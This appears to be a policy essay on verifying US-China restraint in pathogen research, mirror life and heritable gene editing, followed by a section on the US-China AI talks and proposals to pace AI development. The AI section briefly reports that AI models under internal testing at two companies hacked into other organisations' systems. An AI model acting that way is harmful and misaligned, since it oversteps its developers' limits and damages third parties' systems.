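Suppose five of the 1,000 laboratories in the earlier example are breaking the rules, rather than one. Inspections that catch 80% of violators and wrongly flag 5% of honest laboratories would catch four violators and flag about 50 honest laboratories. Only about 7% of the flagged laboratories would be violators.

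| | Violators flagged | Honest laboratories flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visit, 5% false alarms | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| One visit by better inspectors, 1% false alarms | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| A second visit to every laboratory flagged at 5% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 56% |
| Something as distinctive as a missile, 0.01% false alarms | 4 | 0.1 | 98% |

*Illustrative values: 1,000 sites, five violators, and an 80% chance of catching each violator on each visit.*

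The total number of alarms would be almost useless for telling whether a country had violators. A country with none would still produce about 50 alarms, give or take about seven by chance, and one with five violators would produce about 54. Each government could therefore interpret the same results as confirming what it already believed.

Governments would also have to decide how to respond to alarms. If Washington treated every alarm as a breach, the agreement would collapse after the first round of inspections even if China had complied perfectly. If Washington waited for proof, a violator would have much less than an 80% chance of facing consequences, and that is the chance that must exceed the detection threshold.

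A second visit helps only if its errors are independent of the first visit's. A laboratory with messy records will probably still have messy records the next time, and a legitimate biodefence laboratory will look suspicious on every visit. Better inspectors may help more. Yang thinks experienced inspectors can tell whether a site is doing what it claims by touring it, questioning the staff and examining its documents. At one Iraqi vaccine plant, an inspector watched production, discussed it with the staff and could see that they did not know enough about modern methods to make advanced vaccines.

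Counting missiles is much easier than monitoring genetic engineering. A silo has no civilian use, so analysts who find an extra one don't have to work out its purpose. They can photograph it again the next week and show the other government the picture.

### What each tool could show

Declarations are useful even when they are false. UNSCOM noticed that Iraq had named senior officials and technicians but hardly anyone in between, and concluded that Iraq was hiding people. Declarations also make some violations easier to prove. If a government must list every laboratory that works with certain viruses, leaving one out is a breach whatever the motive. But declarations give no reliable information about sites that outsiders haven't discovered.

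Visits can test whether a laboratory's staff and equipment match its declaration, and they work best where the host has least to hide. Yang found Iraqi universities cooperative, while factory owners complained that inspections interrupted their production of milk and fruit juice. The tensest visits were to sensitive sites such as the air force headquarters, where the team grew to almost 100 inspectors. American and Chinese military laboratories would be at least as sensitive, and they are the sites each government most wants to see in the other's country.

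Records of DNA orders are the nearest modern equivalent of Iraq's import records. Companies that make DNA to order know what they sold and to whom, so auditors could look for purchases that do not fit a laboratory's declared work. The mandatory screening that CACDA and NTI recommend would create some of these records in both countries, though they proposed it mainly to stop terrorists. The records would cover only commercial orders, and auditors could not tell from a suspicious order what the DNA was for.

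They would also expose what drug companies were working on. The INF negotiators' sensor suggests a way to avoid this. Software could compare orders with an agreed list of dangerous sequences and disclose only whether there was a match. The two governments would still have to agree on the list, and each would want to be sure the other had not tampered with the software.

Funding audits could show whether a government was obeying its own rule, such as the American ban on federal money for mirror organisms. They would suit universities, which depend on grants and publish their results. They would work less well on secret military budgets, since foreign auditors would have needed much more than published accounts to uncover Biopreparat.

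Investigators can sometimes tell that somebody engineered an organism, and they may be able to trace it to a laboratory whose strains or methods they know. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues value attribution as a deterrent, since an attacker who expects to be identified can also expect punishment. But investigators need an organism to examine, so attribution mostly works after an escape or an attack and cannot reveal what a laboratory keeps in its freezers. They also need samples and access, and the Soviet Union kept outsiders from settling the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak for more than a decade.

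Insiders such as Vladimir Pasechnik in the Soviet Union and Hussein Kamil in Iraq have revealed more about the scale of secret programmes than any other source. They know the purpose of the work, which inspectors can only infer. But nobody can control when an insider defects, and Pasechnik did so about 15 years after Biopreparat began. People may also disbelieve a defector's good news, such as Kamil's statement in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons.

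An agreement could require both countries to protect scientists who report violations to an international body. This might help in an American university, but a Chinese military scientist would take a much greater risk by reporting. Neither government would want its defence researchers talking to foreigners.

Intelligence agencies can tell inspectors where to look. Tucker reports that UNSCOM sent Iraq's declarations to about 60 governments, some of which identified suspect sites that Iraq had left out. But the agencies hesitated to share information that might expose their sources, and UNSCOM's own analysts could not keep the satellite photographs. A government that uses intelligence to catch its rival cheating may be unable to prove it in public. Intelligence can also be wrong. Coe and Vaynman say American analysts relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 2002 that Iraq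 still had weapons programmes. Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them.

These tools work better together, because a legitimate laboratory is unlikely to raise suspicion in several unrelated ways. If a laboratory is missing from the declarations, has bought DNA that does not fit its stated work and has staff who cannot explain what they do, clerical error is not a plausible explanation. UNSCOM got its best results by combining purchase records, interviews and visits. A similar combination might expose a large programme to enhance viruses after some years, but it would probably miss a small team in a military laboratory, which could be enough to cause an epidemic.

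### Whether mirror life is easier to watch

Mirror life would be easier to monitor, at least for now. Under a complete ban, any living mirror organism would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge intent. The work also requires skills that few scientists have. Cuéllar and colleagues think creating mirror life quickly would cost $500 million or more. If so, the programme would be large enough for funding audits and intelligence agencies to have some chance of detecting it.

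False alarms are also less of a problem when there are few laboratories to inspect. Suppose only 20 could attempt the work and one is cheating. The same inspectors as before would raise about one false alarm and have an 80 percent chance of flagging the cheater, so nearly half of all alarms would be real. Inspectors could also revisit all 20 laboratories several times a year, which they could not do with 1,000.

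Purchases of specialised materials might provide another clue. A laboratory building a mirror cell would need mirror-image versions of biological molecules, and few other customers have reason to buy them in quantity. Suppliers could report large orders, which might attract attention as Iraq's imports of growth media did. Such reports will become less useful if mirror drugs succeed, because drug companies will then place large orders too.

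Mirror-biology researchers might notice a violation themselves, because there are few of them and they read one another's papers. Many have also said publicly that nobody should create a mirror organism. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov suspected that the United States was working on an atomic bomb, partly because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. If a leading mirror-biology group suddenly stopped publishing, its colleagues abroad might ask why.

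Compliance would be harder to check if an agreement allowed mirror ribosomes for making drugs but banned them inside cells. Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work in the same laboratory, and they would see commercial secrets, including those of Zhu's group.

A shared register of laboratories and large orders might be enough to police a ban on mirror organisms, since neither country would gain much by cheating. The register would be easiest to set up while there are still few laboratories and large orders to record.

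## Whether each government can bind its own laboratories and companies

A shared register would be only as reliable as what scientists reported to their own governments. The United States and China could sign an agreement in good faith and still break it if a university or company in either country ignored the rules.

In a country with many laboratories, at least one would almost certainly break the rules against its government's wishes. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a country has 1,000 laboratories working with engineered viruses, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of doing so. The chance of at least one breach in a year is about 99%. With only 20 laboratories, it is about 10%. An agreement therefore probably could not treat every breach as the government's own. A rival would need some way to tell a laboratory's disobedience from a government's deliberate cheating. It could look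 at whether the government had already forbidden the work, how it punished the people responsible, and whether it disclosed the breach before someone else found it.

### Scientists who stopped themselves

Scientists began the first pause in genetic engineering without a government order. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other American biologists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried mainly about giving bacteria drug resistance, the ability to make toxins, or genes from animal viruses. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments after other biologists objected.

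In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. They kept a few experiments off limits. The pause had lasted about seven months, and nobody has identified a breach of it.

Biologists kept to the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments partly because it required little of them. Only a few laboratories had mastered the technique, and the people who ran them knew one another. Berg's letter calling for the moratorium had also proposed the Asilomar meeting, so biologists could expect a decision within months. Anyone who broke the moratorium could not have published the results and would have had nothing to sell, since Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

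The organisers of the Asilomar meeting left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended while their government was building up Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme. The meeting is therefore good evidence that scientists who want to publish can restrain one another, but it is not evidence about scientists who work in secret.

In January 2012, after two teams made bird flu able to spread between mammals, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work. The pause lasted about a year. The signatories included Chen Hualan of the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute, so American and Chinese scientists have already joined one voluntary pause on pathogen research.

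In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned the scientists' Asilomar rules into guidelines that bound only institutions taking NIH money. In the late 1970s Congress considered extending them to private companies but never did. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement that would cover all biohazards, including natural germs. NIH's comparison of the two texts (2026) shows that the new rules would also apply only as a condition of funding.

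### Two countries that forbid gene-edited babies

Peer pressure did not stop He Jiankui, then a little-known biologist at a new university in Shenzhen, from creating gene-edited babies. In 2015 a summit organised by the American, British and Chinese science academies had declared that it would be irresponsible to go ahead with heritable editing in patients. In November 2018 He announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and none of them warned the public.

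A Chinese health ministry rule from 2003 forbade the experiment but carried no criminal penalty. Prosecutors instead charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Foreign governments could infer from the sentence that Beijing had not approved the experiment, or at least would not defend it.

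China then tightened its rules. Since March 2021, anyone who implants an edited human embryo can face prison, for up to seven years in the worst cases. *Ethical guideline issued for genome editing* (Wang, 2024) describes a July 2024 guideline from a national ethics committee that calls any clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible and not permitted". The guideline is closer to a conditional pause than a permanent ban, because it leaves open trials once scientists have shown that the technique is safe and effective and there is broad consensus in favour. Shi Jiayou, a law professor at Renmin University, told Wang that it was too early for a law governing the whole field. He also wanted protection for whistleblowers.

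The United States has a similar prohibition, but imposes it in a much odder way, through the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must review a clinical trial before it can begin. Since December 2015, Congress has added a provision, or rider, to the agency's annual budget that forbids it to spend money reviewing any trial in which an embryo carries a deliberate heritable change. The FDA must treat such an application as if it had never arrived, so the waiting period before a trial may start never begins, and no trial can lawfully go ahead.

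Congress has to renew the rider regularly, or it lapses. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped it, and the full committee restored it within weeks. The rider also does not restrict laboratory research. An American who edits embryos with private money and never starts a pregnancy breaks no federal law.

Neither government has made the public commitment that scientists requested in March 2019. Their proposal for a moratorium had 18 signatories from seven countries, including Paul Berg and several researchers in China. It asked each country to pledge not to allow clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. A country could then allow it, but only after giving notice and explaining its reasons. Existing American and Chinese rules do not require this notice, so either government could change its policy without warning the other.

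The gene therapy organisations that called in 2025 for a ten-year halt to embryo editing cannot bind anyone outside their membership. They also have a commercial reason to oppose it, since a scandal over edited babies could damage the reputation of ordinary gene therapy.

Some American investors are funding work on embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe. Manhattan Genomics, another start-up, has similar aims. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rider would not apply.

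In 2016 a baby was born after a New York fertility doctor went to Mexico to transfer an embryo made with mitochondrial replacement, which the rider also blocks. The FDA later told him to stop marketing the technique. A Chinese scientist who went abroad to transfer an edited embryo would be taking a greater risk, because Chinese criminal law generally applies to Chinese citizens abroad.

He Jiankui is still the only person known to have started pregnancies with edited embryos. The laws are probably part of the reason, but the technique is also still unsafe, and most parents who carry a genetic disorder can already screen their embryos instead. The laws will face a harder test if a company shows that editing works.

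### A death that stayed out of public view for 16 months

A gene-editing trial in Shanghai shows how a breach can stay hidden even when local officials know about it. Doctors at Xinhua Hospital tried to correct a mutation in the brain cells of a six-year-old girl with a rare developmental disorder, which did not involve heritable editing. Her parents had paid $860,000 towards the work. She died in March 2025, a week after the treatment. Retraction Watch (2026), which reports on scientific misconduct, made the death public in July 2026 in a joint investigation with the journal Science.

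McCarthy reports in *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* that the hospital's ethics board found a girl's death in a gene-editing trial "definitely related" to the treatment. The board had approved the trial before one of the monkey studies produced its final results. *Brain-directed gene editing ends in death* (Palmgren, 2026) reports that preclinical work had found liver and kidney damage that experts said should have led to further investigation.

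In September 2025 a district health department fined the hospital about $3,600, roughly 0.4% of what the parents had paid, for poor oversight and failing to register the trial properly. The department did not publicise the death. In February 2026 Nature published a paper on the treatment that mentioned neither the trial nor the parents' daughter, and the parents demanded action when they learned of it. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's medical school, with which the hospital is affiliated, opened an inquiry only after the journalists published their story, and Nature added a warning to the paper, as Retraction Watch later reported.

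Joy Zhang, who studies science governance at the University of Kent, told McCarthy that this case was "much more worrying" than He's because it involved established scientists at one of China's most prestigious universities. Yanzhong Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations feared that more cases like it could be hidden. Since 2015, Chinese researchers have run more than a thousand trials of cell and gene therapies under a system with lighter oversight than the national regulator's. In *2 Deaths In China Reopen Gene Therapy Debates*, Haseltine counts a second undisclosed death from gene editing in China.

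American researchers have also failed to report harm. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial in Pennsylvania in 1999. His death became public within weeks, but when NIH checked similar trials, it found that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. The United States tightened its oversight afterwards, as China has now begun to do. Rules that took effect in May 2026 bring trials like the one in Shanghai under a national system and require reports of adverse reactions. Chinese journalists have also covered the Shanghai case, as in Caixin's *Fatal Gene-Editing Experiment Tests China’s Clinical Research Oversight* (2026).

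The delay is the most worrying part for a foreign government. Officials in Shanghai knew enough to impose a fine ten months before the public learned of the death, so the central government either did not know about it or did not disclose it. An agreement that relied on each country to report its own breaches would need officials to pass on information faster than that. The girl's parents had every reason to keep asking questions, whereas a forbidden experiment on a virus might leave no victim to complain.

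### What Washington will no longer fund

US policy on pathogen research has depended heavily on who decides what counts as dangerous. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more harmful or easier to spread. NIH halted 21 projects and later exempted ten of them. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews.

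The campaign group U.S. Right to Know reports in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that an NIH committee helped decide which proposals fell under the pause. The group says that NIH let American-funded work in Wuhan go ahead because it did not meet the pause's definition, and that some of the resulting viruses made mice sicker. The officials and their critics still disagree about whether the definition should have covered this work. NIH had a reason to read the definition narrowly because it was judging research it had chosen to fund.

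The U.S. Government policy dated 20 July 2026 gives decisions about high-risk life science research to a single independent review body. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that agencies would no longer assess their own work, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science. Earlier rules mostly listed particular pathogens, while the new policy covers any biological agent and, as Cobb describes it in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), judges research by its potential consequences.

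In general terms, the seven outcomes that count are:

- making an agent more harmful, which includes creating a mirror organism
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it hardier or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- bringing back an agent that has been eradicated or has died out

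Before applying for funding, researchers must state in writing whether their work could lead to any of these outcomes with serious consequences for society. Each year, the review body may audit up to 25% of the statements that say it could not. Someone who submitted one false denial would therefore have up to a 25% chance of being audited, and someone who submitted four would have up to about a 68% chance of being audited at least once. An audit would expose a false denial only if the auditor recognised the problem.

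Scientists whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop and notify the government within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise or report the danger, they can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. Their university can face the same penalty, so it has a strong reason to monitor their work. For a large American medical school, losing federal funding would be a far heavier penalty than a $3,600 fine.

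The penalties affect only institutions that want federal money. Universities that take it must also report risky work they do with other funding, but companies that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. Several 2025 bills described by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, would mainly restrict federal funding or create a board to approve it. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists independent review and a ban among Congress's options.

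Even private laboratories must register and accept inspections if they keep an agent on the federal list of especially dangerous germs and toxins. A company could still enhance an unlisted virus with its own money.

Research done purely on computers is another exception. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that scientists may use software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once someone proposes to make the agent. Technology executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, want Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders and keep records. This requirement would reach private laboratories when they turn a design into a physical sample.

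### Objections from scientists

Some scientists who want stricter rules dislike the policy's wording. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long advocated tighter controls, says officials could implement it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". For example, the policy includes "epistemic" risks among those researchers should consider, but does not explain what they are. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks the government intends to discourage infectious disease research in general. She points out that scientists do experiments because they often cannot predict the results.

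Gronvall's claim about intent is hard to test, but the projects NIH has stopped support her worry about the effect. Huxiu reports that 40 remain paused and that about half concern tuberculosis, a slow-spreading disease that doctors can treat with antibiotics. NIH probably flagged many of them because tuberculosis researchers study drug resistance, one of the seven outcomes. It also stopped some antibody studies that used no live pathogen. NIH chose these projects under the 2025 executive order, so the new review body may release some of them.

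The American Society for Microbiology says the policy will leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. Better facilities would reduce the risk of accidents at home but do little to reassure a rival that feared a weapons programme. A ban on the experiment could reassure that rival more, if both sides understood what the ban covered.

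A vague definition is also an international problem, because if American scientists cannot tell in advance whether an experiment is forbidden, Chinese officials can hardly judge whether the United States is obeying its own rule.

Implementation is still at an early stage. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) set deadlines of October for the independent review body and mid-November for guidance to universities, although one passage gives departments until January 2027 to issue their guidance. Universities also have until January to set up review committees.

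NIH has gone beyond the seven outcomes in at least one programme. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that in October NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but banned it from searching for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's purpose.

### Cutting off money for research in China

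The new policy calls for the "global cessation" of dangerous gain-of-function research, and HHS, the US health department, has invited "our international partners to join us" in it. That invitation is in tension with the policy's ban on federal funding for any life sciences research in China, even harmless research.

The previous U.S. policy, from 2024, already banned federal funding for two categories of risky research in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, according to *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025). Another NIH policy, in force since October 2025, restricts sharing Americans' tissue samples with such countries.

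American officials have some reason to doubt that funding gives them influence over Chinese laboratories. The Wuhan Institute of Virology received NIH money but failed to hand over laboratory notebooks, and in 2023 HHS barred it from federal funding for ten years.

But the new restriction covers far more than virology. Through joint projects on cancer or malaria, American scientists learn who does what in a Chinese laboratory and whom they can call when something looks wrong. Both countries would need scientists with such contacts to define a dangerous experiment or interpret a suspicious one. The policy still allows international collaboration, and American and Chinese biosecurity experts met in Beijing in November 2025, six months after the executive order began to cut off funding. Senior experts can keep meeting without research grants, but younger scientists will have fewer chances to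 get to know each other.

### What Beijing can order

China's government has broader formal powers than the US government. The Biosecurity Law of 2021 covers private companies as well as state laboratories. It classes biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must first obtain approval or file a record. Separate rules require permission for experiments with highly dangerous pathogens. Anyone who does prohibited research can be fined 1 million to 10 million yuan, and the people responsible can be banned from the field for life.

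Those powers do not ban dangerous gain-of-function research. China has not published a rule that matches the American list of seven outcomes, and its ministries can approve high-risk work if they think it is worthwhile. Officials would know about an approved experiment and might supervise it well, but foreigners might not hear about it.

China's national ethics measures require outside experts to conduct a second review of research that creates new species with major effects on health or the environment. This requirement probably covers mirror organisms, such as mirror bacteria. But the reviewers can approve the research, so the requirement is a weaker restraint than the American refusal to fund such work.

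Under China's Biosecurity Law, the Central Military Commission sets separate rules for the armed forces, based on the law's principles. Ordinary Chinese regulators therefore cannot vouch for military laboratories, which worry American officials most. The American policy covers federal laboratories, but it offers a 30-day review for research that is "critical to national security", compared with about 90 days for other projects. Reviewers must still reject dangerous gain-of-function work under the faster process, but Chinese officials may suspect that they will treat military projects more leniently.

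### Whether the two sets of rules amount to mutual restraint

| Activity | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | No trial can lawfully begin | A crime since 2021 |
| Enhancing dangerous pathogens | No federal money; much private work is legal | Risky work needs approval; no published ban |
| Creating mirror organisms | No federal money | Probably needs a special ethics review; no published ban |

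The two countries already restrain heritable editing in parallel, but neither does so because of the other. Congress passed its rider three years before He Jiankui announced his experiment, and China toughened its rules because of the scandal that followed at home. A quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs therefore gives neither government a reason to drop its rule. But neither has promised the other anything, so each could abandon its rule for purely domestic reasons. If an American company persuaded Congress to let the rider lapse, Chinese researchers could argue that their country was falling behind.

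The United States and China do not even have parallel restraints on pathogen research. The United States has stopped funding one category of it, while China still decides case by case what to allow. Gorbachev answered Bush's nuclear withdrawals in 1991 with cuts of his own, but China does not appear to have answered the American call to end dangerous gain-of-function research. China might find the call easier to accept if the United States had not listed it among the countries whose laboratories are considered unfit for American funding. Chinese officials could also reasonably want to know what the American definition of such research covers before they copy it.

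The two countries are closer to an unsigned agreement on mirror life, since Beijing would only have to announce a rule matching the American one. A Chinese ban under the Biosecurity Law could cover companies as well as universities, but the American rule covers only federal money, so a very rich American could still fund an attempt to create mirror life. Beijing would have good reason to ask Congress for a law that binds private laboratories too.

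## What the US-China talks on AI show

Washington and Beijing have opened talks on artificial intelligence but not on mirror life. AI is a dual-use technology that both governments value far more. So far they have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they have not agreed to any limits on AI development.

### How the talks began

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024 and left without an agreement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. This was easy to promise because neither government wanted software to start a nuclear war. The agreement included no way to check compliance.

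At a conference in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the United States and China both declined to endorse a broader, non-binding declaration on using military AI responsibly. Of the 85 governments present, 35 endorsed it.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Unofficial talks had prepared the way. The National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2026) published recommendations from one such meeting in October 2025, where the American and Chinese delegations urged both countries to keep discussing AI safety despite their major differences.

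Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, says that Washington advertised deals from the May summit while Beijing advertised a doctrine, and calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Ambiguity helps both leaders claim success at a summit, but it would be a serious fault in a rule that laboratories had to follow.

Many Chinese commentators also doubted American motives. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

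### Comparing the American and Chinese accounts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government then published a list of results. The passages on AI are nearly identical. In them, the governments announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The American and Chinese accounts differ most obviously in what they call the technology. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House said both countries had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese list published by Xinhua uses "AI" throughout. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but that does not commit it to using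 the term. The disagreement is harmless here, but it is a bad sign for negotiators who would have to define a banned experiment in two languages.

Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), nobody had said publicly by 17 November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, by contrast, came with rules and regular meetings.

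A vague channel could still be useful. If an American AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's computers, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation if they believed it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the same summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, so the governments may eventually have two ways to explain an accident.

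### What November produced

On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the responsible department, the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

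The presidents met on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue that month, and neither government appears to have published results from one.

Washington's main announcement came the next day, when Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is less specific. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention armed forces. China may have left the military pledge out of a short summary, or Bessent may have interpreted a general remark by Xi as a commitment.

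Bessent also described the pledge in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would ban ship defences that shoot down missiles automatically, which navies already allow because a sailor might react too slowly. The second would change very little, since no government is known to let a computer decide to start a war. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. Nobody outside a command centre could check it, because a human who approves every target a computer suggests without thought looks much like one who considers each carefully.

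Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought "at least minimum guardrails" for AI would be good, but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's appeal for human control. Xi's position sounds more favourable to an agreement, but he has not publicly offered any limits either.

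### Proposals to slow AI down

Some people want the two governments to go much further. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models they were still testing internally had hacked into other organisations' systems. Both companies paused training on their new models, then largely resumed after strengthening safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies later signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development. Both companies endorsed the letter.

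*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, starts from these events. "Pacing" means moderating the speed of AI development, possibly including a pause. The think tank wanted officials to begin discussing pacing before Xi's September visit and proposed five results to aim for. The governments have delivered one of them and part of two others.

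| What the Center for American Progress proposed | What had happened by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | The two governments agreed to set up a channel, without defining an incident |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require slowing down | No published definition |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with no mention of pacing |
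| A joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | No declaration, though Bessent expected to exchange testing methods |
| A joint presidential statement on the danger of losing control of AI | Separate remarks about human control |

The Center for American Progress argues that Washington and Beijing don't need to trust each other to slow down, as long as both understand the danger of losing control of AI. It thinks China's leaders have a selfish reason to care, because an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. They probably worry more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model than about their own companies, which they believe they can control.

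The payoff model gives this argument some support. Suppose G, the gain from developing AI alone, is 10, and B, the benefits a country gets from its own AI whatever its rival does, is also 10. If c, the expected harm from each country's programme, is 20 or more, neither country gains by cheating on a pause, even if nobody would ever find out. But if c is 12, an agreement needs a 36% chance of detecting cheating, and if c is 8, it needs a 67% chance. Self-interest is therefore enough only when the expected harm from a country's programme at least equals everything the country could gain from AI. A government that expects serious but smaller harm will still want inspectors.

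The think tank's fourth proposal requires the least trust. The think tank argues that the United States could gain by publishing research on controlling AI even if China published nothing, because Chinese companies might use it to make their own models safer. This resembles RAND's advice to renounce mirror life whatever others do. But some safety research also makes AI more useful. Training models on human feedback, which began partly as a way to make them follow people's wishes, became a standard step in building commercial chatbots. American companies might reasonably ask which results would help their Chinese competitors.

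Other campaigners want a halt. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training any new model with more than a trillion trillion (10²⁴) calculations. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as many. Countries would monitor smaller runs, down to a hundredth of the limit, and people could keep using existing AI.

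The draft would also ban research that made superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to verify. The halt would nominally be a pause, lasting until development could proceed safely, but like the one in the 2012 proposal on synthetic biology, it could last indefinitely. MIRI concedes that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the draft.

### The case against slowing down

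In September, Bessent rejected a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was describing a trust dilemma, which gives the Center for American Progress some hope, since Chinese cooperation might change his mind. But in November AsiaOne reported his view that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government that wants a permanent lead will not be satisfied by a rival's promise to stop, because it would have to stop too and could not pull further ahead.

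American officials also object to international control in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. That position would rule out MIRI's treaty and probably any inspectorate, but not parallel restraint, in which each government would write its own rules and leave the other to do the same.

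Beijing has conditions too. In late August, China's state broadcaster published a post that many observers took as a signal of the government's position. The broadcaster asked the United States to distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and to prove that any rules would apply to American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has largely met the second condition, because it had already delayed or restricted the release of several American models while leaving Chinese ones alone. However, the administration has kept its framework for approving models secret, so Chinese officials cannot know whether the rules are strict.

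The first condition is harder to meet because American restrictions on advanced chips serve both security and competition. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department announced a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Earlier controls had restricted chip exports to China, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips remotely, for example in a Malaysian data centre. The new rule restricts that access too, and Bessent said after the summit that it "has been curtailed", AsiaOne reports.

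The rule applies only to China and, if it works, will slow AI development there, whereas a pacing agreement would try to slow it in both countries. Chinese officials who already suspected that American safety proposals were meant to hold China back now have better evidence. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the strains on relations after the summit.

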